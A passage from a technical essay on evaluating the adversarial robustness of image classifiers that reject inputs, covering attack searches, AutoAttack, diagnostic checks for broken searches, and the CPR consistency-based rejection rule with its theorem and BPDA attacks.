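A rejection search for a confidence threshold needs no target class, but the evaluator may repeat it at several radii. Testing ten values of α, including 0, takes up to nine searches, because at α = 0 the evaluator only has to classify the clean image. The total is again 27,000 steps per image, or fewer for images that have already failed.

### Which point to keep

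The last point of a search is often not the best one. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used software libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded. In one published evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms its input images, this discarded a successful point for 33% of the images.

Chen and colleagues keep the point with the best objective value from the whole search. This is safe when the objective ranks inputs exactly as the rule does, as confidence does for a confidence threshold. When the objective only approximates the rule, as the reject probability does for a network with an extra reject class, the search may find a rejected point and then discard it for an accepted one with a higher reject probability. Some rejections on that network may therefore have gone uncounted.

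The remedy is to apply the real rule at every step and keep any point that meets the goal. For rules based on output probabilities, this adds almost no computation because the forward pass has already produced the logits. Checking a consistency rule takes much more computation because each check requires its own search.

Keeping the best objective value is also useful, because a single run then covers every threshold. For defences that can reject inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting how the choice of threshold affects accuracy on clean data. An evaluator who has kept the lowest confidence found near each image can plot the success of the rejection search against the same thresholds.

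A rejected point shows that there is a rejection within any radius at least as large as the point's distance from the clean image, which may be less than the radius searched. In the two-pixel example, the search found a rejected point at a distance of 0.3. Bisecting the line between that point and the clean image finds rejected points down to a distance of about 0.271.

### Combining results image by image

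Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | miss | success |
| 2 | success | success | success |
| 3 | miss | success | success |
| 4 | miss | miss | miss |
| 5 | miss | miss | miss |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Reporting the stronger attack's average would give 40%, although the evaluator already has failures for three of the five images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. If *s*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on image *i* and 0 otherwise, the combined success rate is

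$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a\, s_a(x_i)$$

Combining attacks can substantially lower the measured robust accuracy even when their averages are close. For one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, two attacks left robust accuracies of 29.73% and 29.10%. Counting an image as robust only if it withstood both of these and two much weaker attacks lowered the figure to 26.93%.

Random starts, step sizes and target classes combine in the same way. Adding a weak attack never makes the combined result worse, but near-copies of an attack add little because they tend to fail on the same images. In each case, the evaluator must count an attempt as a success only if it meets the goal of the search, such as getting the classifier to accept a wrong answer.

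### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced along with Auto-PGD, combines four attacks image by image, with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class, also with 100 iterations for each of nine targets.
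- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

This comes to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries per image, far fewer than the 27,000 steps above. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points.

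AutoAttack tries to change the class, whatever the confidence. Its DLR objective ignores confidence by design. In its basic form, the objective is the best wrong logit minus the true logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For copy B of the 60 sign, with logits of 0.5, 3 and 0, this gives 2.5 / 3 = 0.833. Dividing all three logits by ten leaves the objective at 0.833 but lowers the confidence from 0.883 to 0.397, so a rule with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first input and reject the second. The targeted version in AutoAttack is also unaffected by scaling the logits. FAB has the same problem as DeepFool, because it stops on or very near a class boundary.

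Pintor and colleagues tested both versions of Auto-PGD on two defences that reject inputs, using 100 images for each. On the detector that had kept 77% accuracy under raw gradients, the cross-entropy version reduced accuracy to 3% and the DLR version to 68%. On the classifier by Sotgiu and colleagues, the figures were 2% and 20%. That classifier gives nearly equal scores to inputs far from its training data, which makes the denominator of the DLR objective tiny. Attacks adapted to the two defences reduced accuracy to 1% and 3%, about the same as the cross-entropy version. An attack built for ordinary classifiers can therefore succeed against a rejection rule, but the evaluator can't know in advance which one will. Auto-PGD accepts any objective, so it can also use one designed for a rejection or evasion search.

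AutoAttack is still the usual test for classifiers that always answer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several radii. Accuracy under fixed-step PGD also remains a standard metric, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

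*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a review with a testing tool, rates the question of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". Two programs for the same attack may not perform equally well, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations on a public leaderboard.

### Symptoms of a broken search

A search can fail because the classifier is robust or because something is wrong with the search. Carlini and colleagues list tests that help tell the two causes apart, and Pintor and colleagues turn several of them into automatic checks.

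| Symptom | Test |
|---|---|
| Success does not grow with the radius | Repeat the search at larger radii, up to no limit at all |
| Random sampling finds failures that gradients miss | Try at least 10,000 random neighbours of each image |
| More iterations keep finding new cases | Double the number of iterations |
| One large step does better than many small ones | Run a single-step attack for comparison |
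| The gradient is zero almost everywhere | Count the zero entries, then rescale the logits |
| The search misses a failure that is known to exist | Run it on a deliberately weakened classifier |

A larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one, so an image with a failure at a small radius must also have one at every larger radius. With no limit on the perturbation, an evasion search should always succeed, because it could turn the image into an accepted picture of another class. A rejection search with a confidence threshold above one half should also succeed, because gradually changing the image into another class must produce a rejected image along the way. A network with an extra reject class may never use that class, so finding no rejections at any radius does not prove that the search is broken.

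Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size against a network by Stutz and colleagues, apparently trained with CCAT. The attack failed on all ten images they tried, which made the 90% robust accuracy it had left at the usual budget of 8/255 hard to believe. HCMOA had left Chen and colleagues' own CCAT network with a robust accuracy of only 27.7% on CIFAR-10. But unlimited attacks also failed on two to five of the ten images for each of five other networks, so such failures call for a closer look and do not by themselves show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

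Random sampling is normally a very poor attack. If one neighbour in a billion causes a failure, a million random tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. So if random sampling succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack allows a similar comparison because it uses the classifier's scores, not its gradients, to choose among random changes. On one CIFAR-10 defence with very noisy gradients, it reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%. RobustBench now flags networks for which Square Attack is the strongest of the four attacks it runs.

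Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including ordinary adversarially trained ones. Chen and colleagues used it in their evasion searches, as part of AutoAttack, but their rejection searches on networks with a confidence threshold used only gradients. Those rejection searches may therefore have missed some rejections on MNIST, and it would be useful to add a random search for low confidence.

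Doubling the iterations is the simplest test of whether a search has finished. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a group of networks, trained to differ from one another, that their designers had tested with ten steps of PGD. Accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the search ran for 100 steps. Their automatic check flags a search as unfinished if at least 1% of the total improvement in its best objective value came in the last ten steps. The check would not catch a search that has settled at a poor point, like the one at (−0.3, −0.3) in the two-pixel example, so the evaluator should add restarts as well as steps.

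Researchers can overlook these symptoms even in their own results. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined Sabre, a defence that had shown higher accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD than under a single step. The original evaluation had not included random noise or a gradient-free attack. According to the paper, fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

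Gradients can also vanish when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and a computer may round it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network where this happened at almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant gave a much more accurate result. A search for low confidence has the same problem, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to one minus the confidence. For the clean 60 sign, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, one minus the confidence is 0.156, but with logits of 30, 10 and 0 it is about two billionths. A search that maximises the log-probability of a wrong class avoids this problem, because its gradient is large while that class is still improbable.

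Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing an attack on a deliberately broken model. If the classifier uses a confidence threshold, the evaluator could raise it to 0.84, just below the clean 60 sign's confidence of 0.844, so that a tiny change to the image should cause a refusal. For a network with a reject class, the evaluator could similarly add a constant to the reject logit until the clean image is barely accepted. If a rejection search still finds no refusals near such images, its failure to find them with the original settings is weak evidence about the classifier.

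## Rules that attack their own input, and how to test them

A rule based on output probabilities needs only one pass through the network, but a consistency rule has to search for a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Chen and colleagues built a consistency rule, *consistent prediction-based rejection* (CPR), that runs this search with projected gradient descent. To test CPR, an evaluator therefore has to search for inputs that trigger or evade it, while CPR runs its own search around each one.

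### The rule line by line

CPR needs a *base classifier*, an ordinary network that always outputs a class, and three settings: a *consistency radius* ε̃, a number of steps *m* and a step size η. Given an input *x*, which someone may already have altered, CPR works as follows.

1. Compute the predicted class ŷ of *x*.
2. Start a search at *x* itself, without random noise.
3. Take *m* steps of PGD within ε̃ of *x* to raise −log *h*<sub>ŷ</sub>, and so lower the probability of the predicted class.
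4. Call the last point *T*(*x*) and compute its predicted class.
5. If the two classes differ, reject *x*. Otherwise answer ŷ.

The rule uses the predicted class instead of the true label, so it can run on any input. Because the search has no random start, the same input always gets the same decision. Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4 of the 255 grey levels, and 10 steps of 0.001.

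Suppose the search can lower the gap between the two largest logits by at most 0.5 on the road signs. On the clean 60 sign the gap is 2, so the class stays the same and CPR answers "speed limit 60". On copy A the gap is 0.4, so the class changes to 80 and CPR rejects the image. On copy B the wrong class leads by 2.5, so the class stays the same and CPR answers "speed limit 80".

The idea is older than CPR. Laidlaw and Feizi proposed in 2019 that a classifier abstain on inputs within a fixed distance of its decision boundary, and Tramèr used the same construction in a proof. Chen and colleagues say they were the first to implement and evaluate such a rule systematically, although Laidlaw and Feizi had already tested a version on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own method.

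### What a perfect search would guarantee

Imagine a version of CPR whose search never misses a class change. Write *f*\* for the base classifier and *f*<sub>δ</sub> for this ideal rule, where δ is the consistency radius as a fraction of the budget ε. The rule *f*<sub>δ</sub> rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary and otherwise answers as *f*\* does. Theorem 1 in the paper by Chen and colleagues bounds its robust error with rejection at every α, where αε is the distance within which a refusal counts as a failure:

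$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha) \;\le\; R_{\epsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The right-hand side is the base classifier's ordinary robust error at a different budget, ε′. If ε′ is smaller than ε, the rule turns robustness at ε′ into robustness at the full budget ε.

The proof shows that if *f*<sub>δ</sub> fails on an image, then *f*\* must make a mistake within ε′ of that image. There are two ways *f*<sub>δ</sub> can fail.

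If the rule refuses a neighbour *x*′ within αε of the clean image, then some point within δε of *x*′ has a different predicted class from *x*′. At most one of the two predictions can be correct, so *f*\* makes a mistake within (α + δ)ε of the clean image.

If the rule accepts a wrong answer at a neighbour *x*″ within ε of the clean image, then every point within δε of *x*″ has the same wrong class. The point a fraction δ of the way from *x*″ to the clean image is at most δε from *x*″, so it also has the wrong class, and it lies within (1 − δ)ε of the clean image.

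Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but neither step depends on there being only two. They also show that no better bound holds in general. If two images with different labels lie closer together than αε, any classifier must fail on at least one of them.

In their main example, every point is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary and δ = 1/4. With a budget of ε = 8 grey levels, the points are at least 6 levels from the boundary and the rule rejects inputs within 2 levels of it. The table shows what happens to a point that starts 6.5 levels away and moves straight towards the boundary.

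| Change, in grey levels | Position relative to the boundary | Base classifier | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 on the correct side | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 2.5 on the correct side | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 1.5 on the correct side | Correct | Reject |
| 8 | 1.5 on the wrong side | Wrong | Reject |

The base classifier fails on this point because a change of 8 levels produces a wrong answer. The ideal rule never accepts a wrong answer within the budget and refuses nothing within 4 levels, so it passes for every α up to one half. The same holds for every other point in the example, except exact ties. The rule's total robust loss is therefore zero for any step loss that stops penalising refusals at or before half the budget.

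Beyond that distance the guarantee weakens. At α = 1, the theorem only bounds the rule's error by the base classifier's error at (1 + δ)ε, a distance larger than the budget. A wider radius tightens the bound at small α but loosens it at large α. The best choice for a given α is δ = (1 − α)/2, where the two terms in ε′ are equal. For α = 0 this gives δ = 1/2 and ε′ = ε/2, the case Tramèr proved.

The radii that Chen and colleagues chose correspond to δ = 1/3 on MNIST and about 0.175 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, at the budgets used in training. For a base classifier that makes no mistakes on clean data, they derive the ideal rule's exact error curve in their appendix. The curve is flat up to α = 1 − 2δ, which is 1/3 on MNIST and about 0.65 on the other two datasets, and can rise after that. This fits the MNIST results, where CPR did well under the step losses but did worse than a plain confidence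 threshold under the gentler ramps.

### What the rule's own search can miss

The implemented rule uses PGD, so its rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. If PGD finds a class change, the change is real. Laidlaw and Feizi write this as a one-way implication, in which a successful attack within a given radius proves that the boundary is at least that close. The converse holds only if the attack always succeeds when success is possible. If PGD misses a class change, CPR accepts an input that the ideal rule would reject.

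Half of the theorem therefore still holds. CPR rejects only inputs that the ideal rule also rejects, so a rejection within αε still implies a mistake by the base classifier within (α + δ)ε. The argument about accepted mistakes fails because it relies on every point around an accepted input having the same class.

Suppose an attacker exploits this with an input where the wrong class leads by 2. In one direction, the lead falls gradually to 1.5 at the edge of the consistency radius. In another, it first rises to 2.2, then falls below zero before the edge. PGD follows the first direction and finds no class change, so CPR accepts the wrong answer. CPR also checks only the last point of its search, so it misses a class change that appears at an earlier step and then disappears.

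The published results hint that CPR's search does miss class changes. In the MNIST tests with a budget of 0.4 and a consistency radius of 0.1, the theorem with α = 0 implies that the ideal rule cannot fail on more images than the base classifier misclassifies within 0.3. Attacks at 0.3 broke the TRADES base network on 10.7% of the 1,000 images, but CPR on top of TRADES failed on 13.3% at 0.4. So for at least 26 images, either the attacks on the base network missed a mistake within 0.3 or CPR missed a class change within 0.1.

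To distinguish the two explanations, an evaluator could take each misclassified input that CPR accepts, move it a quarter of the way back to the clean image (a distance of at most 0.1), and run the base classifier there. If the predicted class changes, CPR's own search missed that change. There is no such conflict for the adversarially trained network, where the failure rate is 15.3% for the base classifier at 0.3 and 9.6% for CPR at 0.4.

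Longer searches should miss fewer changes. Chen and colleagues found that more steps improve robustness at α = 0 and can reduce it at large α, as expected if the extra steps make the rule reject more inputs. The gains soon became small, which is reassuring about the inputs they tried, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which the inner search does worst.

### A gradient for a search inside a search

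To attack CPR by gradient descent, an evaluator needs to know how *T*(*x*) changes with *x*. *T*(*x*) is the endpoint of ten or twenty steps, each of which uses the sign of a gradient, and it has no formula. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed a way around such obstacles, called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces the awkward component with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If the component is a function *g* whose output is close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This special case is the *straight-through* gradient:

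$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

When the attack is applied to CPR, each step runs the rule's search from the current point *z* to *T*(*z*), computes the gradient at *T*(*z*), and uses that gradient to move *z*. The forward pass has to run the actual search, not the approximation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

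Chen and colleagues justify the approximation by the small consistency radius, which keeps *T*(*x*) close to *x*. When the inner search takes sign steps of fixed size, its total movement, *s*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) − *x*, depends only on the signs of the gradients along the way. A change in *x* too small to flip any of these signs leaves *s*(*x*) unchanged, so *T*(*x*) moves by exactly as much as *x* does. The straight-through gradient is therefore exact between sign flips, except at pixels that the search clips at black or white.

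When the inner search reverses direction in one pixel, that pixel of *T*(*x*) can jump by twice the radius, which is 0.2 on MNIST and 0.011 on the other two datasets. An attacker who wants to send the inner search the wrong way has to cause such jumps, but the straight-through gradient contains no information about how to cause them. The approximation is reasonable when the outcome depends mainly on where *x* is, which is more likely with a small radius, but poor when the outcome depends on steering the inner search.

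Smooth replacements for the sign and the projection can supply some of the missing information. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) presents a defence that also runs an adversarial search on its input, but passes the result to the classifier instead of using it to reject. Its designers attacked it with the identity and with smooth replacements for both operations, and a BPDA attack found adversarial examples when the defence's search had too few steps. Gradients computed through a long loop can also vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues suggest avoiding this by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged, but CPR's search changes nearly every input.

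The identity has had mixed results elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues used it and related techniques to fully break six of nine recent defences and partly break a seventh. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), PGD with the true gradient always did better than PGD with the identity, though the comparison covered only two images. For defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that attackers use the identity because exact gradients take too much time and memory, but that this ignores how the cleaning affects the gradient. An evaluator can confirm that a straight-through attack succeeded by running the real rule, but a failed attack may be due to the approximation.

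The nested search also takes much more computation. On CIFAR-10, each step of the attack needs ten passes for the inner search and about two more for the gradients at *z* and *T*(*z*), so an evasion search of 27,000 steps per image takes roughly 324,000 passes. Athalye and colleagues say that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, but Chen and colleagues gave BPDA the same 200 iterations as their other searches.

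### Three searches for a refusal

CPR rejects *z* when the base classifier predicts different classes at *z* and *T*(*z*). Chen and colleagues tried three objectives for finding a rejected input near a clean image.

The Low Confidence Inner Attack (LCIA) lowers the confidence at *z* without using *T*(*z*), so it needs no approximate gradient. It relies on the rule's own search to push the predicted class down further. If that class has only a narrow lead at *z*, it will probably lose the lead by *T*(*z*).

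Confidence, however, measures the margin at a point, while the rule depends on the distance to a class change. Suppose one neighbour has a confidence of 0.599, from a margin of 0.4, and its margin falls by 2 for each unit of pixel change, so the boundary is 0.2 away. A second neighbour has a confidence of 0.881, from a margin of 2, but its margin falls by 40 per unit, so the boundary is only 0.05 away. With a radius of 0.1, CPR accepts the first and rejects the second, but LCIA selects the first, which has the lower confidence.

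The Consistent Low Confidence Inner Attack (CLCIA) lowers the confidence at both points by maximising

$$-\log h_{\max}(z) - \log h_{\max}(T(z))$$

with the same smoothing of the maximum as in LCIA. This takes the rule's search into account, but it favours doubt at *T*(*z*) when the rule needs a different class there. If *T*(*z*) belongs firmly to another class, the rule rejects *z*, yet the high confidence at *T*(*z*) counts against it.

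The Prediction Disagreement Inner Attack (PDIA) looks for a class that is likely at *z* and unlikely at *T*(*z*). For each class *j*, including the true one, it maximises

$$\log h_j(z) - \log h_j(T(z))$$

and keeps the result with the largest value. This is closer to what the rule checks, but a difference of logarithms measures ratios. A class that falls from 5% to 0.1% scores higher than one that falls from 60% to 5%, although only the second fall is likely to change the prediction.

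Three invented inputs show how these objectives can go wrong. The last column uses the logits at *T*(*z*) and gives the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class predicted at *z*. CPR rejects exactly when this difference is positive.

| Probabilities at *z* | Probabilities at *T*(*z*) | CPR | LCIA | CLCIA | PDIA | Margin at *T*(*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 | Accept | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.06 | −0.45 |
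| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | Reject | 0.51 | 0.62 | 2.48 | 2.89 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.199, 0.001 | Accept | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3.91 | −1.39 |

LCIA and CLCIA would choose the first input and PDIA would choose the third, but CPR accepts both. Only the margin would select the input that CPR rejects. Chen and colleagues did not use the margin, but an evaluator could optimise it with the same straight-through gradient.

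### The search for an accepted mistake

To get past CPR, a wrong class has to be the prediction at *z* and stay the prediction at *T*(*z*). The Consistent High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (CHCMOA) takes each wrong class *j* in turn and maximises

$$\log h_j(z) + \log h_j(T(z))$$

The attack keeps the result with the highest sum of log probabilities over all wrong classes. It is certain to succeed if the wrong class has a probability above one half at both *z* and *T*(*z*). However, a failure can have a higher sum than a success. Probabilities of 0.99 at *z* and 0.45 at *T*(*z*) give a sum of −0.81, but another class may lead at *T*(*z*) with 0.55, and CPR then rejects the input. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 give a lower sum, −1.03, yet CPR accepts the wrong answer.

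Chen and colleagues also ran HCMOA, which raises the probability of a wrong class at *z* alone, because a confident prediction should be harder for the rule's search to overturn. The remaining search, AutoAttack, only tries to change the class. The table shows the percentage of images that withstood each search at α = 0, so a lower percentage means a stronger search.

| Base network | AutoAttack | HCMOA | CHCMOA | All three |
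|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 55.8 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.1 |

CHCMOA was the strongest on every network, but on CIFAR-10 it beat HCMOA by only one or two images in a thousand. The consistency radius there is 1.4 grey levels, which keeps *T*(*z*) so close to *z* that looking ahead adds little. On MNIST, where the radius is a third of the budget, CHCMOA found roughly twice as many failures as either of the others.

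### How much the choice of rejection search matters

To compare the rejection searches, Chen and colleagues measured robustness at α = 1, where any rejection within the full budget counts as a failure. They kept the evasion searches fixed and added one rejection search at a time. The first column of numbers shows the base network without rejection, for comparison.

| Base network | No rejection | CPR, LCIA | CPR, CLCIA | CPR, PDIA |
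|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7 | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1 | 42.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0 | 51.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6 | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7 | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

The adversarially trained MNIST network appears 65.8% robust under one search and 12.3% robust under another, so an evaluator who used only one search could have overestimated its robustness by more than 50 percentage points. PDIA is the weakest of the three searches on this network but the strongest on the TRADES network, where it reduces measured robustness to 0.4%.

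Against a perfect search, the ideal rule's robustness on MNIST at α = 1 would be 0%, because every image has an input within the budget of 0.3 that the rule rejects. Attacks with a budget of 0.4 made both base networks misclassify every image, so the predicted class changes somewhere on the line from each clean image to its misclassified version. If it changes within 0.3 of the clean image, the ideal rule rejects inputs next to the change. If it changes between 0.3 and 0.4, the point at 0.3 is within 0.1 of the change, so the rule rejects that point. The 12.3% robustness that remains under CLCIA must therefore come from rejections that CLCIA failed to find or from class changes that CPR's own search missed.

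On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the simplest search, LCIA, did best on all four networks. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10, its result was 44.4%, against 48.3% and 48.5% for the other searches. The small radius probably explains this too, because it makes confidence at *z* a good predictor of what happens at *T*(*z*), and LCIA has exact gradients.

Comparison with the base network shows that CLCIA and PDIA missed rejections at α = 1. If the base network misclassifies a neighbour within the budget, the predicted class changes somewhere between the original input and that neighbour, and the ideal rule rejects inputs where it changes. The ideal rule's robustness at α = 1 therefore cannot exceed the base network's. CLCIA's figures are above that limit on all four networks, and PDIA's are above it on three. CPR's PGD might miss some of these class changes, but inputs very close to one should be the easiest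 for it to reject.

As a fourth search, the evaluator could bisect the line from a known mistake back to the clean image, as with a confidence threshold, and apply the rule right next to the point where the predicted class changes. This would take little compute. A random search that queries the real rule would also help, because all three existing rejection searches rely on gradients.

Chen and colleagues report robustness against all three searches combined, so it is no higher than the lowest figure in each row.

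### CPR against the other methods

CPR has two total robust losses, one for each way of training the base network. The next table compares the lower of the two with the lowest total robust loss among the five other methods. The penalty for refusing altered images rises from zero, left to right.

| Dataset and budget | Step, α₀ = 0: others / CPR | Ramp, *t* = 2: others / CPR | Ramp, *t* = 1: others / CPR |
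|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.245 / 0.096 | 0.955 / 0.187 | 0.977 / 0.340 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.471 / 0.380 | 0.475 / 0.390 | 0.480 / 0.409 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.874 / 0.813 | 0.874 / 0.816 | 0.874 / 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 / 0.429 | 0.503 / 0.438 | 0.507 / 0.457 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 / 0.781 | 0.849 / 0.787 | 0.849 / 0.800 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every cell except the ones already noted on MNIST, at the training budget of 0.3 under the gentler ramps. Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract a relative reduction of at least 7.3% on CIFAR-10. This holds for the five losses in their main results, but under the linear ramp at 16/255 their appendix gives a loss of 0.800 for CPR against 0.849, a reduction of 5.8%.

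The ramp figures are also less precise than they look. Chen and colleagues measured the error at α = 0.5 and α = 1 and interpolated between them. The linear ramp puts half its weight on that interval, where CPR's error on MNIST rises steeply. With *t* = 4, the interval gets only about 6% of the weight.

On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, CPR achieved its lead while rejecting fewer clean images than the confidence threshold (9.57% compared with 13.00%). Its accuracy on the accepted images was slightly lower, at 89.05% compared with 90.55%.

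Searching for nearby inputs takes far more computation for every prediction, because the search runs whether or not anyone is attacking. CPR needs *m* forward and *m* backward passes for the search, plus two forward passes for the predictions. With ten steps, that is twelve forward and ten backward passes for each CIFAR-10 image, compared with one forward pass for a confidence threshold. Laidlaw and Feizi listed the extra computation as a drawback of their version, and it was one reason they turned to a network with an extra reject class. In their experiments, that network made fewer errors than the distance-based rule on both clean and attacked images. Chen and colleagues found the opposite order with a reject-class network trained with a different method, so the comparison may depend on how the network learns when to abstain.

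Tramèr's link between detection and classification at half the budget can be used to check whether results like these are plausible. When he applied it to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. CPR's robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with at least that accuracy at 4/255, which is unremarkable, though a claim can pass this check and still be too high.

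CPR's losses may be more optimistic than those of the confidence threshold, because the searches against the threshold had exact gradients, while those that account for CPR's inner search had straight-through gradients and no extra iterations to compensate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CPR leads by 0.071 when refusals carry no penalty, so the lead would disappear if a better search found accepted mistakes on another 71 of the 1,000 images.

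### Another attack on the same kind of rule

Nobody appears to have published an attack on the CPR networks since then. The closest test is in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with the CPR paper. The paper is mainly about a defence that also trains on the test inputs, but it includes, as a baseline, an adversarially trained network that uses PGD to check for a class change within a quarter of the budget (2/255 on CIFAR-10).

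Their attack replaces the question of whether the class changes with a distance. From a candidate *z*, it searches within the rejection radius for the point *p*(*z*) where the two largest class probabilities are closest to equal. If the boundary is inside the radius, this search should stop when it gets there. If the boundary is farther away, the search should run to the edge. A long distance between *z* and *p*(*z*) therefore suggests that the rule will accept *z*, and the attack maximises

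$$-\log h_y(z) + \lambda\,\lVert z - p(z)\rVert$$

The first term lowers the probability of the true class, and the second keeps *z* away from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the network with rejection had a robust accuracy of 59.2% under AutoAttack, 52.4% under PGD on the cross-entropy and 45.8% under the new objective. On MNIST, robust accuracy varied little, from 98.0% under AutoAttack to 97.3%.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried a version that takes each wrong class in turn and looks for a point whose whole neighbourhood is assigned that class. Its objective is almost the same as CHCMOA's. They say their distance-based objective can be significantly stronger, but the results table has no figure for the class-by-class version.

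If that ranking also held for CPR, CPR's evasion results would be too favourable. The new objective lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 13.4 points from AutoAttack's figure, while CHCMOA lowered it by 3.3 points on Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The 45.8% is also only one point above the 44.8% that Palumbo and colleagues report for adversarial training without rejection.

Their numbers are hard to reconcile with one another, though. Another table in the paper gives 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection on CIFAR-10, under an attack with the same objective. That is higher than the 59.2% under the weaker AutoAttack in the first comparison, so the two tables probably describe different networks or settings. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and running the distance-based objective on their networks would show whether CPR still leads on CIFAR-10.

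## Searching for an accepted neighbour in order to answer

When a rule rejects an input, someone else still has to classify it. A defender can try to avoid this by searching nearby for an input whose prediction is confident enough for the rule to accept, then returning that neighbour's class. CPR also searches near the input, but rejects it if it finds a change of class.

### The most confident neighbour

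Wu and colleagues proposed such a search in 2018 and called it the *Highly Confident Near Neighbour* (HCNN). Given an input *x*, which someone may have altered, HCNN looks within a search radius ξ for

$$\underset{z \in \mathcal{N}(x,\xi)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \big( h_{\max}(z) - \lambda\,|z - x| \big)$$

and returns the network's prediction there. The constant λ sets the penalty for moving away from *x*. Suppose the search around a doubtful road sign finds a neighbour at distance 0.002 that the network reads as 60 with confidence 0.80, and another at distance 0.010 that it reads as 80 with confidence 0.85. With λ = 0 the answer is 80. With λ = 10 the scores are 0.78 and 0.75, so the answer is 60.

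The version without a distance penalty is the *Most Confident Neighbour* (MCN). A third version returns the nearest input whose confidence reaches a threshold *p*. If the original input already reaches the threshold, it is its own nearest confident neighbour and keeps its predicted class. MCN, by contrast, searches around every input, so it can change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

To find the most confident neighbour, Wu and colleagues search, for each class *j*, for the input that maximises *h*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*) − λ|*z* − *x*|, and keep the best result. Each search is a targeted attack, so they propose using existing attack algorithms as solvers, under the heading "Attacks as Defenses". With λ = 0, each search has the same solution as one of the searches in HCMOA, the evasion search that raises one wrong class at a time. The defender searches around the input as received and includes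 all ten classes, because the true class is unknown. Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing the ten searches with one that uses entropy instead of confidence, although entropy and confidence can rank inputs differently.

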